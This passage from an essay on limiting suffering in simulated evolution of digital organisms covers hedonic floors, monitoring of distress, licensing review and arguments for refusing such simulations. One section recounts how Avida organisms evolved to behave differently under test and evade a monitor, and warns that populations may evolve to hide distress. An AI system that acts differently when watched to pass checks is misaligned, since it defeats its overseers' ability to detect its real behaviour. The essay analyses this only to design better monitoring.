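Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Contactless body temperature assessment for signalling humane endpoints*, tried to find a better threshold for removing mice with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a study. They note that many researchers wait until an animal is close to death, which prevents little of the suffering. If animals are removed too early, however, the study loses data and needs more animals. The team compared temperature under the skin, read from an implanted chip, with surface temperature, recorded by a thermal camera. Temperature under the skin showed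 promise for predicting which mice would not recover, and in the severe form of the disease it did better than weight loss, the usual criterion. Surface temperature was not a reliable predictor.

Suppose a similar threshold in the reference example removes 80% of doomed organisms two steps before they would die, but also removes 20% of those that would have bred. The simulation then needs 125,000 newborns per generation to produce 10,000 breeders, and exposure falls by 28%, to 512,000 units. If the threshold removed every doomed organism two steps early and no future breeders, exposure would fall to 352,000 units.

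Unlike in a laboratory, taking a reading in a simulation need not disturb the animal. Miranda and colleagues had to give up measuring tail temperature because holding a mouse warmed its tail within seconds. But they could check their other readings against whether each mouse recovered. No such check exists for feelings, so a designer might choose a reading that predicts death very well but is a poor measure of distress.

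### Access, monitor, prevent

Any lower limit on experience requires a way to tell how good or bad an experience is. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) describes a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent, which Saad developed with Bradley. Under this strategy, people could create an advanced digital mind only if they had a way of knowing what it feels. They would then monitor its internal states and prevent it from entering any that indicate suffering.

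Saad and Bradley adapt Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument to infer what a silicon brain would experience if it were conscious. In the thought experiment, scientists replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, a tenth of the brain at a time. If the finished silicon brain would see the apple as green, at least one of the ten replacements should cause a sizeable change in experience. By switching that tenth back and forth between neurons and chips, the scientists could make the person's experience of the apple flip between red and green. Yet the person would notice nothing and would keep saying that the apple looked the same, because the chips and neurons work identically. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change, so they conclude that if the silicon brain is conscious, its experiences are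 similar to those of the original.

The strategy requires only that a gradual series of replacements could connect the digital mind to a normal human, not that anyone carry them out. Researchers could then use what they know about signs of suffering in human brains to recognise suffering in the digital one. They could prevent it by shielding the mind from harmful stimuli or by changing how it processes them. Cutting out its pain centre is not allowed under the basic strategy, because that would break the match with a human brain. Saad and Bradley consider relaxing this rule to allow a form of compression, in which the range of negative feelings is narrower and even the most harmful stimuli cause only mild pain.

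The strategy suits copies of human brains but fits evolved organisms poorly. Saad and Bradley say that artificial evolution is unlikely to produce minds that work like human ones, so applying the strategy strictly would forbid evolving any advanced mind. They do not say exactly how complex a system must be to count as advanced, so it is unclear whether a simulated fish would qualify.

Starting with an emulation of a real animal whose signs of distress biologists understand would partly solve the problem. Saad and Bradley leave extending their argument to animals for future work. One obstacle is that the argument relies on a rational subject who would notice a change in experience, and it is less obvious that a fish would notice.

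The signs would also become less reliable as the population evolved. Saad and Bradley discuss building new minds through small, tested modifications, and accept that each one would make us less sure what the resulting mind feels. Evolution also works through small modifications, but nobody tests them. If a sign of distress had a 99.9% chance of keeping its meaning from one generation to the next, it would have a 37% chance of keeping it for 1,000 generations.

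### Why evolution may restore stronger feelings

A gene for stronger distress spreads only if the behavior it causes leads to more offspring, and a floor can make this more likely. If the floor makes thorn bushes and predators feel equally bad, animals that confuse the two die more often, and any mutation that helps tell them apart is an advantage. That mutation might produce a harmless reflex, or it might restore the strong aversive state that the designer wanted to exclude.

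Suppose such a mutation gives its carriers 5% more surviving offspring than their rivals. Unless chance eliminated it early, it could spread from one in 10,000 breeders to half of them in about 190 generations, well within a 1,000-generation run.

What an animal treats as good or bad can evolve. David Ackley and Michael Littman showed this with simulated agents in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Each agent inherited one network that rated its situation and another that chose its actions. The rating network stayed the same for life, while the agent learned to favour actions that improved its rating. Agents survived longer if their inherited ratings led them to learn useful behaviour. A floor on rewards from the outside world would not have limited these ratings, because they came from inside the agent.

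Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the rewards that selection should favour. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent for its states of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

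| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent therefore did best when thirst felt bad, so to speak, even though thirst did not count towards its fitness. Every set of rewards that beat the best fitness-only set penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. So if a designer removed an unpleasant feeling of thirst, selection might well bring it back.

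But the best penalty was small. On a scale from −1 to 1, hungry agents got 0.04 less reward when they were also thirsty. Larger penalties made agents spend too much time drinking and too little eating. This is encouraging for a hedonic floor, since a floor of −0.1 would have allowed the best rewards, though a floor of zero would have excluded them. Agents that got a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly, presumably because they had no negative rewards to push them to explore.

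The agents were hungry nearly all the time, because a meal satisfied them for only one step. The best rewards therefore kept them in a slightly negative state for most of their lives. If negative rewards feel bad, a floor can prevent agony but still leave the population mildly unhappy almost all the time.

Selection may be harsher in a world with predators, because an animal cannot learn from its own death and has to fear predators beforehand. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, prey evolved more negative rewards for seeing predators when the predators had larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch.

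### Selection for hiding or exaggerating distress

A program that responds to distress also changes which animals leave offspring. If it removes any animal whose measured well-being falls too low, mutations that keep the measurement high will spread, whether or not they make the animal feel better. The population could evolve to suffer in a way that the program does not detect.

A story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) shows how this could happen. Ofria, a co-creator of Avida, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program paused, tested the mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's unchanging inputs,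 so the program didn't eliminate them.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating organisms that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

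A designer who sets a hedonic floor should therefore monitor animals throughout their normal lives, not just in occasional tests. This would still be less reliable than Ofria's solution, because he could count copies directly, while a designer has only indirect signs of distress.

Rescuing distressed animals causes the opposite problem. If the program feeds any animal whose distress reaches a threshold, selection will favour animals that reach it quickly, and the population may evolve to suffer more easily. To avoid both problems, the program could pause an animal at the threshold and assign it the average number of offspring that similar animals have had. Differences in how well animals cope with severe distress would then no longer affect which of them breed. This method would require data on similar animals.

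### Where to enforce the floor

A lower limit on bad experience is weakest when it is set in the genes of the first generation, because mutations would soon change the mild feelings a designer gave the founders. In Kanagawa and Doya's program, most mutations to inherited rewards are small, but the distribution has long tails, and about one newborn in 1,250 gets a reward weight at least 10 units below its parent's. With 100,000 newborns per generation, about 80 in each generation would have such a mutation.

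The program can instead enforce limits whenever a gene mutates. Kanagawa and Doya did this by resetting any weight below −100 or above 100 to the nearest limit. Since the reward for seeing a predator is a tenth of the weight multiplied by how close the predator is, seeing one can never lower a prey animal's reward by more than 10 units per step. They added the limits to keep the calculations stable and found that they seldom affected evolution. In the run they examined most closely, most prey late in the simulation had weights between −40 and 0 for seeing predators. A humane limit of, say, −5 would affect evolution much more, and selection would keep favoring lower weights.

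Such limits work in Kanagawa and Doya's program because only four numbers can evolve, and fixed formulas turn them into rewards. Their earlier study, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), also let agents inherit mutated rewards but kept the learning method fixed. If the sensors and brain could also evolve, a mutation might make the predator signal ten times as strong before the limited gene acted on it, or create a new pathway that bypassed the gene.

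A simulator can also cap the distress signal at a fixed limit at every step. Mutations can't change this rule because it is in the simulator's code, not the genome. The cap would undo the effect of a stronger predator signal, but it would not limit distress that arises through a new pathway. The designer could also allow animals to learn only through a reward channel that the simulator controls. This would remove much of the advantage of an alternative pathway, though a large evolved network might still adjust its behaviour without that channel.

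Perhaps the best protection is a lower limit that hardly affects survival. If animals can still rank dangers accurately, a mutation that restores stronger distress gives them little advantage. A designer could use the curve that levels off, reduce noise in the signal so that small differences remain clear, and add reflexes for emergencies. The designer would still have to guard against random changes to the limit, but selection would not favor them.

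### What research loses

An engineer who wants a capable design probably loses little by setting a lower limit, provided the animals can still distinguish dangers. Singh and colleagues' best agents needed only mild penalties, although their world was very simple.

A lower limit is a bigger drawback for researchers who study extreme stress. A simulated animal at the limit feels the same in serious trouble as in a catastrophe, so it may never panic, abandon its young or give up. Sepsis researchers face a similar conflict because they need animals to become ill to study the illness.

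A lower limit also interferes with research on the evolution of pain and fear. Suppose that without a limit, prey would evolve an average weight of −15 for seeing predators with small mouths and −30 for seeing those with large mouths. With a limit of −10, both averages might end up close to −10. A researcher who ignored the limit would conclude that the predators' hunting ability made no difference.

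It is harder to predict how a lower limit would affect the variation in outcomes between runs, because the limit may matter in some runs and not in others. In two of Kanagawa and Doya's five standard runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong attraction to other prey. A limit on negative rewards would do little in those runs. In the other three, where fear was more common, the limit might weaken fear enough for more populations to evolve towards living in groups.

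Researchers could measure some of these effects before simulating anything likely to be sentient. Kanagawa and Doya's runs each took about 40 hours on a computer with one graphics processor. Five runs at each of four lower limits would take about 800 hours, and would show how high the limit can be set before these very simple prey evolve differently.

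## Reviewing a simulation before it runs, and the case for not running it

Every measure described so far may leave some suffering in place, so someone has to decide whether a planned simulation should run at all. The closest existing model is the licensing of animal experiments, in which reviewers weigh the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

### How Britain licenses animal experiments

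The British government must evaluate the plan for an animal research project before licensing it. Under the 1986 Act's rules on *Personal and project licences*, the work needs a scientific, educational or legal justification, a purpose that warrants using animals, and a design that is as humane as possible. Reviewers also classify the likely severity of each procedure. If any procedure is severe or the animals are primates, the government must assess the project again afterwards.

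*The Harm–Benefit Analysis Process* (Animals in Science Regulation Unit, 2015) describes how the unit's inspectors apply these rules. They expect a specific benefit, such as finding out how a tumour develops its blood supply to help design a drug, rather than just "cancer research". Humane endpoints limit the suffering in each procedure. No benefit can justify severe pain or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

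Inspectors seldom reject a formal application outright, because researchers have usually revised or withdrawn unsuitable ones by then. A low rejection rate may therefore mean either that early advice works well or that reviewers approve nearly everything.

### How well such reviews work

Pound and Nicol (2018), in *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions*, compared the harm done in 212 studies, which used about 27,000 animals, with what medicine later gained from them. They used Bateson's cube, which plots animal suffering, the likelihood of benefit and the importance of the research, and marks some combinations of the three as unacceptable. Fewer than 7% of the studies were acceptable in hindsight. Most came from the United States and all were published between 1967 and 2005, so the result doesn't test British licensing. They also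 gave no credit for purely scientific insights. Still, the result suggests that researchers and reviewers expected far more benefit than patients received.

*Reviewing the Review* (Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues, 2021) examined a small sample of 18 animal research applications and decisions in Sweden. None of the decisions explained how the committee had evaluated the three Rs, and most lacked the harm-benefit analysis that the law requires. This was partly because the application form had no place for some of the information the committees needed.

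In animal research, benefits seem harder to judge than harms. Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, argue that nobody can assess the benefit to society in advance, because research is too uncertain. *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation* similarly finds that committees are well placed to assess harms but less equipped to assess benefits. For a simulation, the harms would be just as hard to judge, since reviewers would not know whether the organisms feel anything.

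If two designs would answer the research question equally well, reviewers can reject the one that exposes the simulated organisms to more potential suffering, without having to weigh harm against benefit. This comparison is probably the most useful thing a review of simulations could do, and it requires only a rough idea of what suffering is like for the organisms.

### A review for simulated evolution

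Suppose a team wants to simulate fish-like prey in detail, to learn whether the prey evolve stronger fear when predators catch them more easily. The reviewers would first ask the team for a precise question and for the results that would count as an answer. "Understanding evolution" would be too vague.

They would then ask whether the study needs to simulate any creatures in detail. Kanagawa and Doya already found this effect in very simple creatures. Repeating their study with creatures that might be sentient makes sense only if the simple version leaves out something important, such as fear that continues after the predator has gone.

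If detailed lives are necessary, the reviewers have to set their number. A standard formula gives the number of runs in each of two groups that provides an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the typical variation between runs and Δ is the smallest difference the team cares about. Each group needs about 16 runs if Δ equals σ, and 64 if Δ is half of σ. In the reference example without protections, the study with 16 runs per group would involve 2.9 billion early deaths, and the one with 64 would involve 11.5 billion. The team should therefore have to explain why a small difference would matter.

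This team next decides how to protect the remaining organisms. It can't remove the predators, but it could use scripted ones and remove prey painlessly when a predator catches them.

Finally, the reviewers would set conditions for stopping the simulation, which might be that the question has an answer, that signs of distress pass a limit, or that the organisms' nervous systems become more complex than the reviewers had expected. The program should pause itself, because hundreds of generations might pass before a person read a warning. Unlike a laboratory, it can freeze the whole population while the reviewers meet, so none of the animals would suffer in the meantime.

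A British project licence lasts up to five years, but a simulation might run a thousand generations in a day. Permission should therefore cover a number of generations instead of a period of time. It should also lapse if the population evolves into something the reviewers never considered.

### When measures interfere with each other

Reviewers who consider each measure separately can miss how the measures work together. In *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), the NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for replacing, refining and reducing the use of animals in research, describes a similar problem in animal licensing. Applications list optional steps, but reviewers can't tell which ones researchers will use on the same animal. The centre recommends a table showing the typical and the worst combination of steps for each protocol. Reviewers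 of a simulation could ask for a similar table.

The reductions from different measures often overlap. In the reference example, painless deletion at step 30 cuts exposure to 52% of the original, and a surrogate that picks 5,000 organisms that all survive to breed cuts it to 7%. Using both leaves 50,000 units per generation, not the roughly 26,000 (3.6%) that multiplying the two percentages would give, because the surrogate has already prevented every early death and deletion brings no further reduction.

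Some measures need data from lives that other measures prevent or cut short. A surrogate, for example, has to learn from organisms that have lived. If the program also stops every organism at step 20, no one can check the surrogate's predictions about adult success, because no organism reaches adulthood.

A surrogate can be trained partly on the detailed lives simulated for a coarse model. Suppose the surrogate needs 5,000 detailed lives per generation and the coarse model needs a random sample of 2,000. If the surrogate also uses the random sample, the program may need only 5,000 lives in total instead of 7,000. The other 3,000 can't be added to the random sample as they are, because the surrogate selected them for looking promising and they would make the population look fitter than it is.

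A hedonic floor distorts the lives used to correct a coarse model. Suppose 10% of prey would normally survive, but only 8% do with a floor, because the floor makes it harder for them to tell a predator from a thorn bush. The detailed lives all have the floor, so the program corrects the coarse model to 8%, and the whole population evolves under the wrong death rate. Simulating more of these lives makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,200 lives with the floor and 3,200 without it, and the second group would experience the suffering the floor was meant to prevent.

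A floor on the distress signal can also disable a humane endpoint. If the program removes any animal whose signal reaches −5, but the floor stops the signal at −2, the program will never remove an animal.

Removing predators changes how well early traits predict adult success. Suppose the program scores young prey on how quickly they startle, and this score has a genetic correlation of 0.6 with adult success when there are predators. Without predators, a quick startle mostly wastes energy, and the correlation might fall to 0.1. Early selection would then need about 10,000 generations, instead of 1,670, to match 1,000 generations of direct selection. If the correlation became negative, early selection would make adults less successful. A designer should settle the environment first, then measure the correlations and train the surrogate in that environment.

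Researchers could look for such problems using creatures too simple to raise much concern. Eight measures form 28 pairs, so testing every pair, each measure alone and a version with no measures would take 37 setups. At five runs each and 40 hours per run, as in Kanagawa and Doya's study, this would take 7,400 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten days on thirty. These tests would not reveal problems that need three measures together or that arise only in complex animals.

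### The case for refusal

Some people think that no review should approve evolving sentient beings. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, characters let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse, a simulated universe with simplified physical laws. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan says his biggest regret about the book is treating this idea uncritically. He says anyone who did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. Our own ancestors went through the same thing, but he thinks this gives us no right to inflict it on others. He accepts using genetic algorithms to produce programs for simple tasks, but objects to breeding, assessing and killing sentient programs, and says that an AI made this way would have every right to despise its creators.

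*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is a short story about this. A billionaire, Daniel Cliff, wants to evolve human-level AI on an extremely fast processor. He tells Julie Dehghani, a researcher he hopes to hire, that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering. She asks what right they have to inflict any at all, and leaves. Daniel goes ahead with crab-like creatures called Phites. At one point he erases ten million of them in an instant and feels no guilt, because he thinks his extinctions are surely "the most painless in history".

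Later Daniel uses famines to push the Phites towards language. He considers letting them starve more quickly, but his chief engineer points out that they would then be intensely motivated for less time, which would make success less likely. Daniel keeps the slow starvation and tells himself that their suffering is shallow. He abolishes death only when the Phites begin to speak and he finds that they talk about grief. The computer then has no more room, so he has to stop births, which distresses the Phites in a new way.

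The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that minds need hunger to evolve or that real builders would act like Daniel. Scarcity that limits births instead of causing starvation might have served him just as well. The story is an argument about incentives. Daniel adopts protections for the Phites only when they don't threaten his goal, and he both decides how much they suffer and gains from their suffering. An independent review would help with this conflict of interest, and a rule like Britain's absolute limit would probably have forbidden the famines.

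In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposes a much broader worldwide ban, until 2050, on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He describes biological evolution as the first explosion of suffering on Earth and wants to prevent a second one in machines. He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. The possible increase here is dramatic and perhaps irreversible, and nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. He would also support research on artificial suffering, and would end the ban early or extend it depending on the results.

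Metzinger also gives a reason to doubt that protections would last. On his account, which Agarwal and Edelman build on, a mind that could recognize its model of itself as only a model would not suffer. But he thinks evolution has rarely produced such minds, because this recognition takes extra computation. A simulated population designed with this ability might therefore evolve to lose it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) discusses his case and expresses doubt that anything could do the job of pain without suffering. If nothing can, gradients of well-being would fail too.

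*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as he states it. Even someone who accepts this would need to be very confident that simulated organisms can't feel before treating a run with billions of them as harmless.

### Power over creatures that cannot leave

There are grounds besides suffering for refusing to run a simulation. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) assumes that researchers can prevent needless suffering in emulated minds and asks what would still be wrong. He starts from a definition in which someone is vulnerable to you if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from you, and you are free to withhold it. Emulated minds fit this definition very well, because whoever controls the computer can edit or erase them.

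Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but with a device in its body that lets you control its moods or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, but wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, whether it is right to accept depends on whether institutions can restrain whoever holds the device. He considers licences, monitoring and ethics boards, but finds little solid evidence that such boards protect research subjects. The people who run them can also be selfish or ignorant.

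His own suggestion is to have agencies compete to protect emulations. Human-like emulations could earn money, pay an agency, and switch if the service was poor. Animal-like ones can't do this, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Nearly all the organisms in a simulation of evolution would be animal-like, so they would have only this weaker protection. They would also lack the good prospects that made the genie's offer acceptable, since nine in ten die before they breed in the reference example.

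Chomanski does not support a ban because he thinks it would give up possible benefits and encourage black markets. Gualeni (2020), in *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, sets a condition that may amount to a ban. He discusses games and training simulations, and argues that worlds built for human purposes will inevitably harm and frustrate any artificial beings in them that deserve moral consideration. He accepts including these beings only if they can find out what a world is like, choose whether to enter it, and leave when they want. He rejects designing them to be content with their limits, which he compares to a lobotomy.

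An organism can't agree to be born, and a simulated fish couldn't understand a request for consent later. A designer could offer an exit to any mind that evolved far enough to use it, but selection would favor those that stayed. If half the population started with an inherited tendency that made one in ten carriers leave before breeding each generation, only about 0.003% would still have it after 100 generations. If nobody was leaving by then, that would be weak evidence that they wanted to be there.

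### Whether the organisms benefit from existing

One argument against refusing to run a simulation is that its organisms may have lives worth living, which they would not otherwise have. In "Crystal Nights", Daniel asks Julie whether she isn't grateful to exist despite her ancestors' suffering. She answers that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and that humans could not have come into existence any other way. Daniel, however, could wait and build a mind by other means.

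The strength of the reply also depends heavily on how the simulation works. Suppose each ordinary step of life in the reference example is mildly pleasant and worth 1, while each of the last two steps before an early death is worth −20. An organism that dies at step 30 has a life worth −12, and one that lives to breed has a life worth 100. The total for a generation is −80,000, and nine out of ten organisms would have been better off not existing. With painless deletion at step 30, the total becomes 3.7 million and every life is worth living. The reply may therefore justify a simulation that spares organisms painful deaths, but it is a poor defence of one that faithfully reproduces them.

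The pleasant lives a simulation would create are a weaker reason to run it than they seem. Many people think we have a duty not to create miserable beings but no duty to create happy ones. On that view, the pleasant lives can't make up for even a few terrible ones. And if the aim were to benefit the organisms, evolution would be a strange way to do it, since a designer could create animals with good lives directly.

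### Whether the knowledge is worth it

Knowledge gained from a simulation might prevent more suffering than the simulation causes, for example by leading to better pain relief for animals, which could justify running it in principle. But the old animal studies are a reason not to rely on hoped-for benefits.

Twenty runs of the reference example have a total exposure of about 14 billion units. If there is a 1% chance that the results lead anyone to prevent suffering, they would have to prevent 1.4 trillion units in that case for the expected benefit to equal the exposure. There must also be no gentler way to get the results, and someone must act on them. A specific study of pain might meet these conditions. A study done out of curiosity about how often intelligence evolves probably would not, unless something important depended on the answer.

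Metzinger wants more research on artificial suffering, but he admits that the research needed to prevent such suffering may be what first creates it. This is a reason to do as much of this research as possible with theory and very simple creatures.

### Whether refusing only leaves the field to others

Daniel also argues that if he doesn't run the simulation, someone with worse intentions will. Julie rightly asks how his project would stop that person. Suppose a rival's simulation would contain 100 units of suffering and a humane one would contain 20. Running the humane one reduces the expected total only if it lowers the chance of the rival's run by more than 20 percentage points.

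That might happen if the first success made later attempts pointless, but it could also show rivals that the method works. Daniel eventually licenses his processor technology to raise money. A team worried about harsher simulations could instead develop protections on simple creatures and publish them, which might make other people's simulations gentler without adding a new one. Chomanski's point about black markets is a reason for governments to regulate instead of banning, but it doesn't give any particular team a reason to go ahead.

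### Whether partial measures make a wrongful project look acceptable

Humane measures might also increase suffering by making people more willing to run simulations. Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, reports something similar. He says the group removed artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw them as a threat to a marketing story in which "ethics" was "an elegant public decoration".

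This risk is greatest with measures that sound humane but reduce exposure only a little. Painless deletion at step 30 cuts exposure in the reference example by 48%, so it increases total exposure if it leads people to run more than about 1.9 times as many simulations. Giving every organism enough food and limiting births cuts exposure by 86%, so people would have to run more than seven times as many simulations to cancel out the reduction.

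Animal research offers some reassurance. The Home Office counted 2.54 million procedures on living animals in Great Britain in 2025, the lowest number since the 1986 Act. Many things could have caused this, but it shows that a system built on reducing harm need not lead to ever more experiments. Simulations may be different, though, because computing keeps getting cheaper and programs are easy to copy.

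Reviewers can guard against false reassurance by comparing each proposal with not running the simulation, as well as with a harsher version. An 86% reduction still leaves the reference example with an exposure of 100 million units over 1,000 generations. If the research question would not justify creating that much suffering, reviewers should reject the proposal, even if the original plan was much worse.
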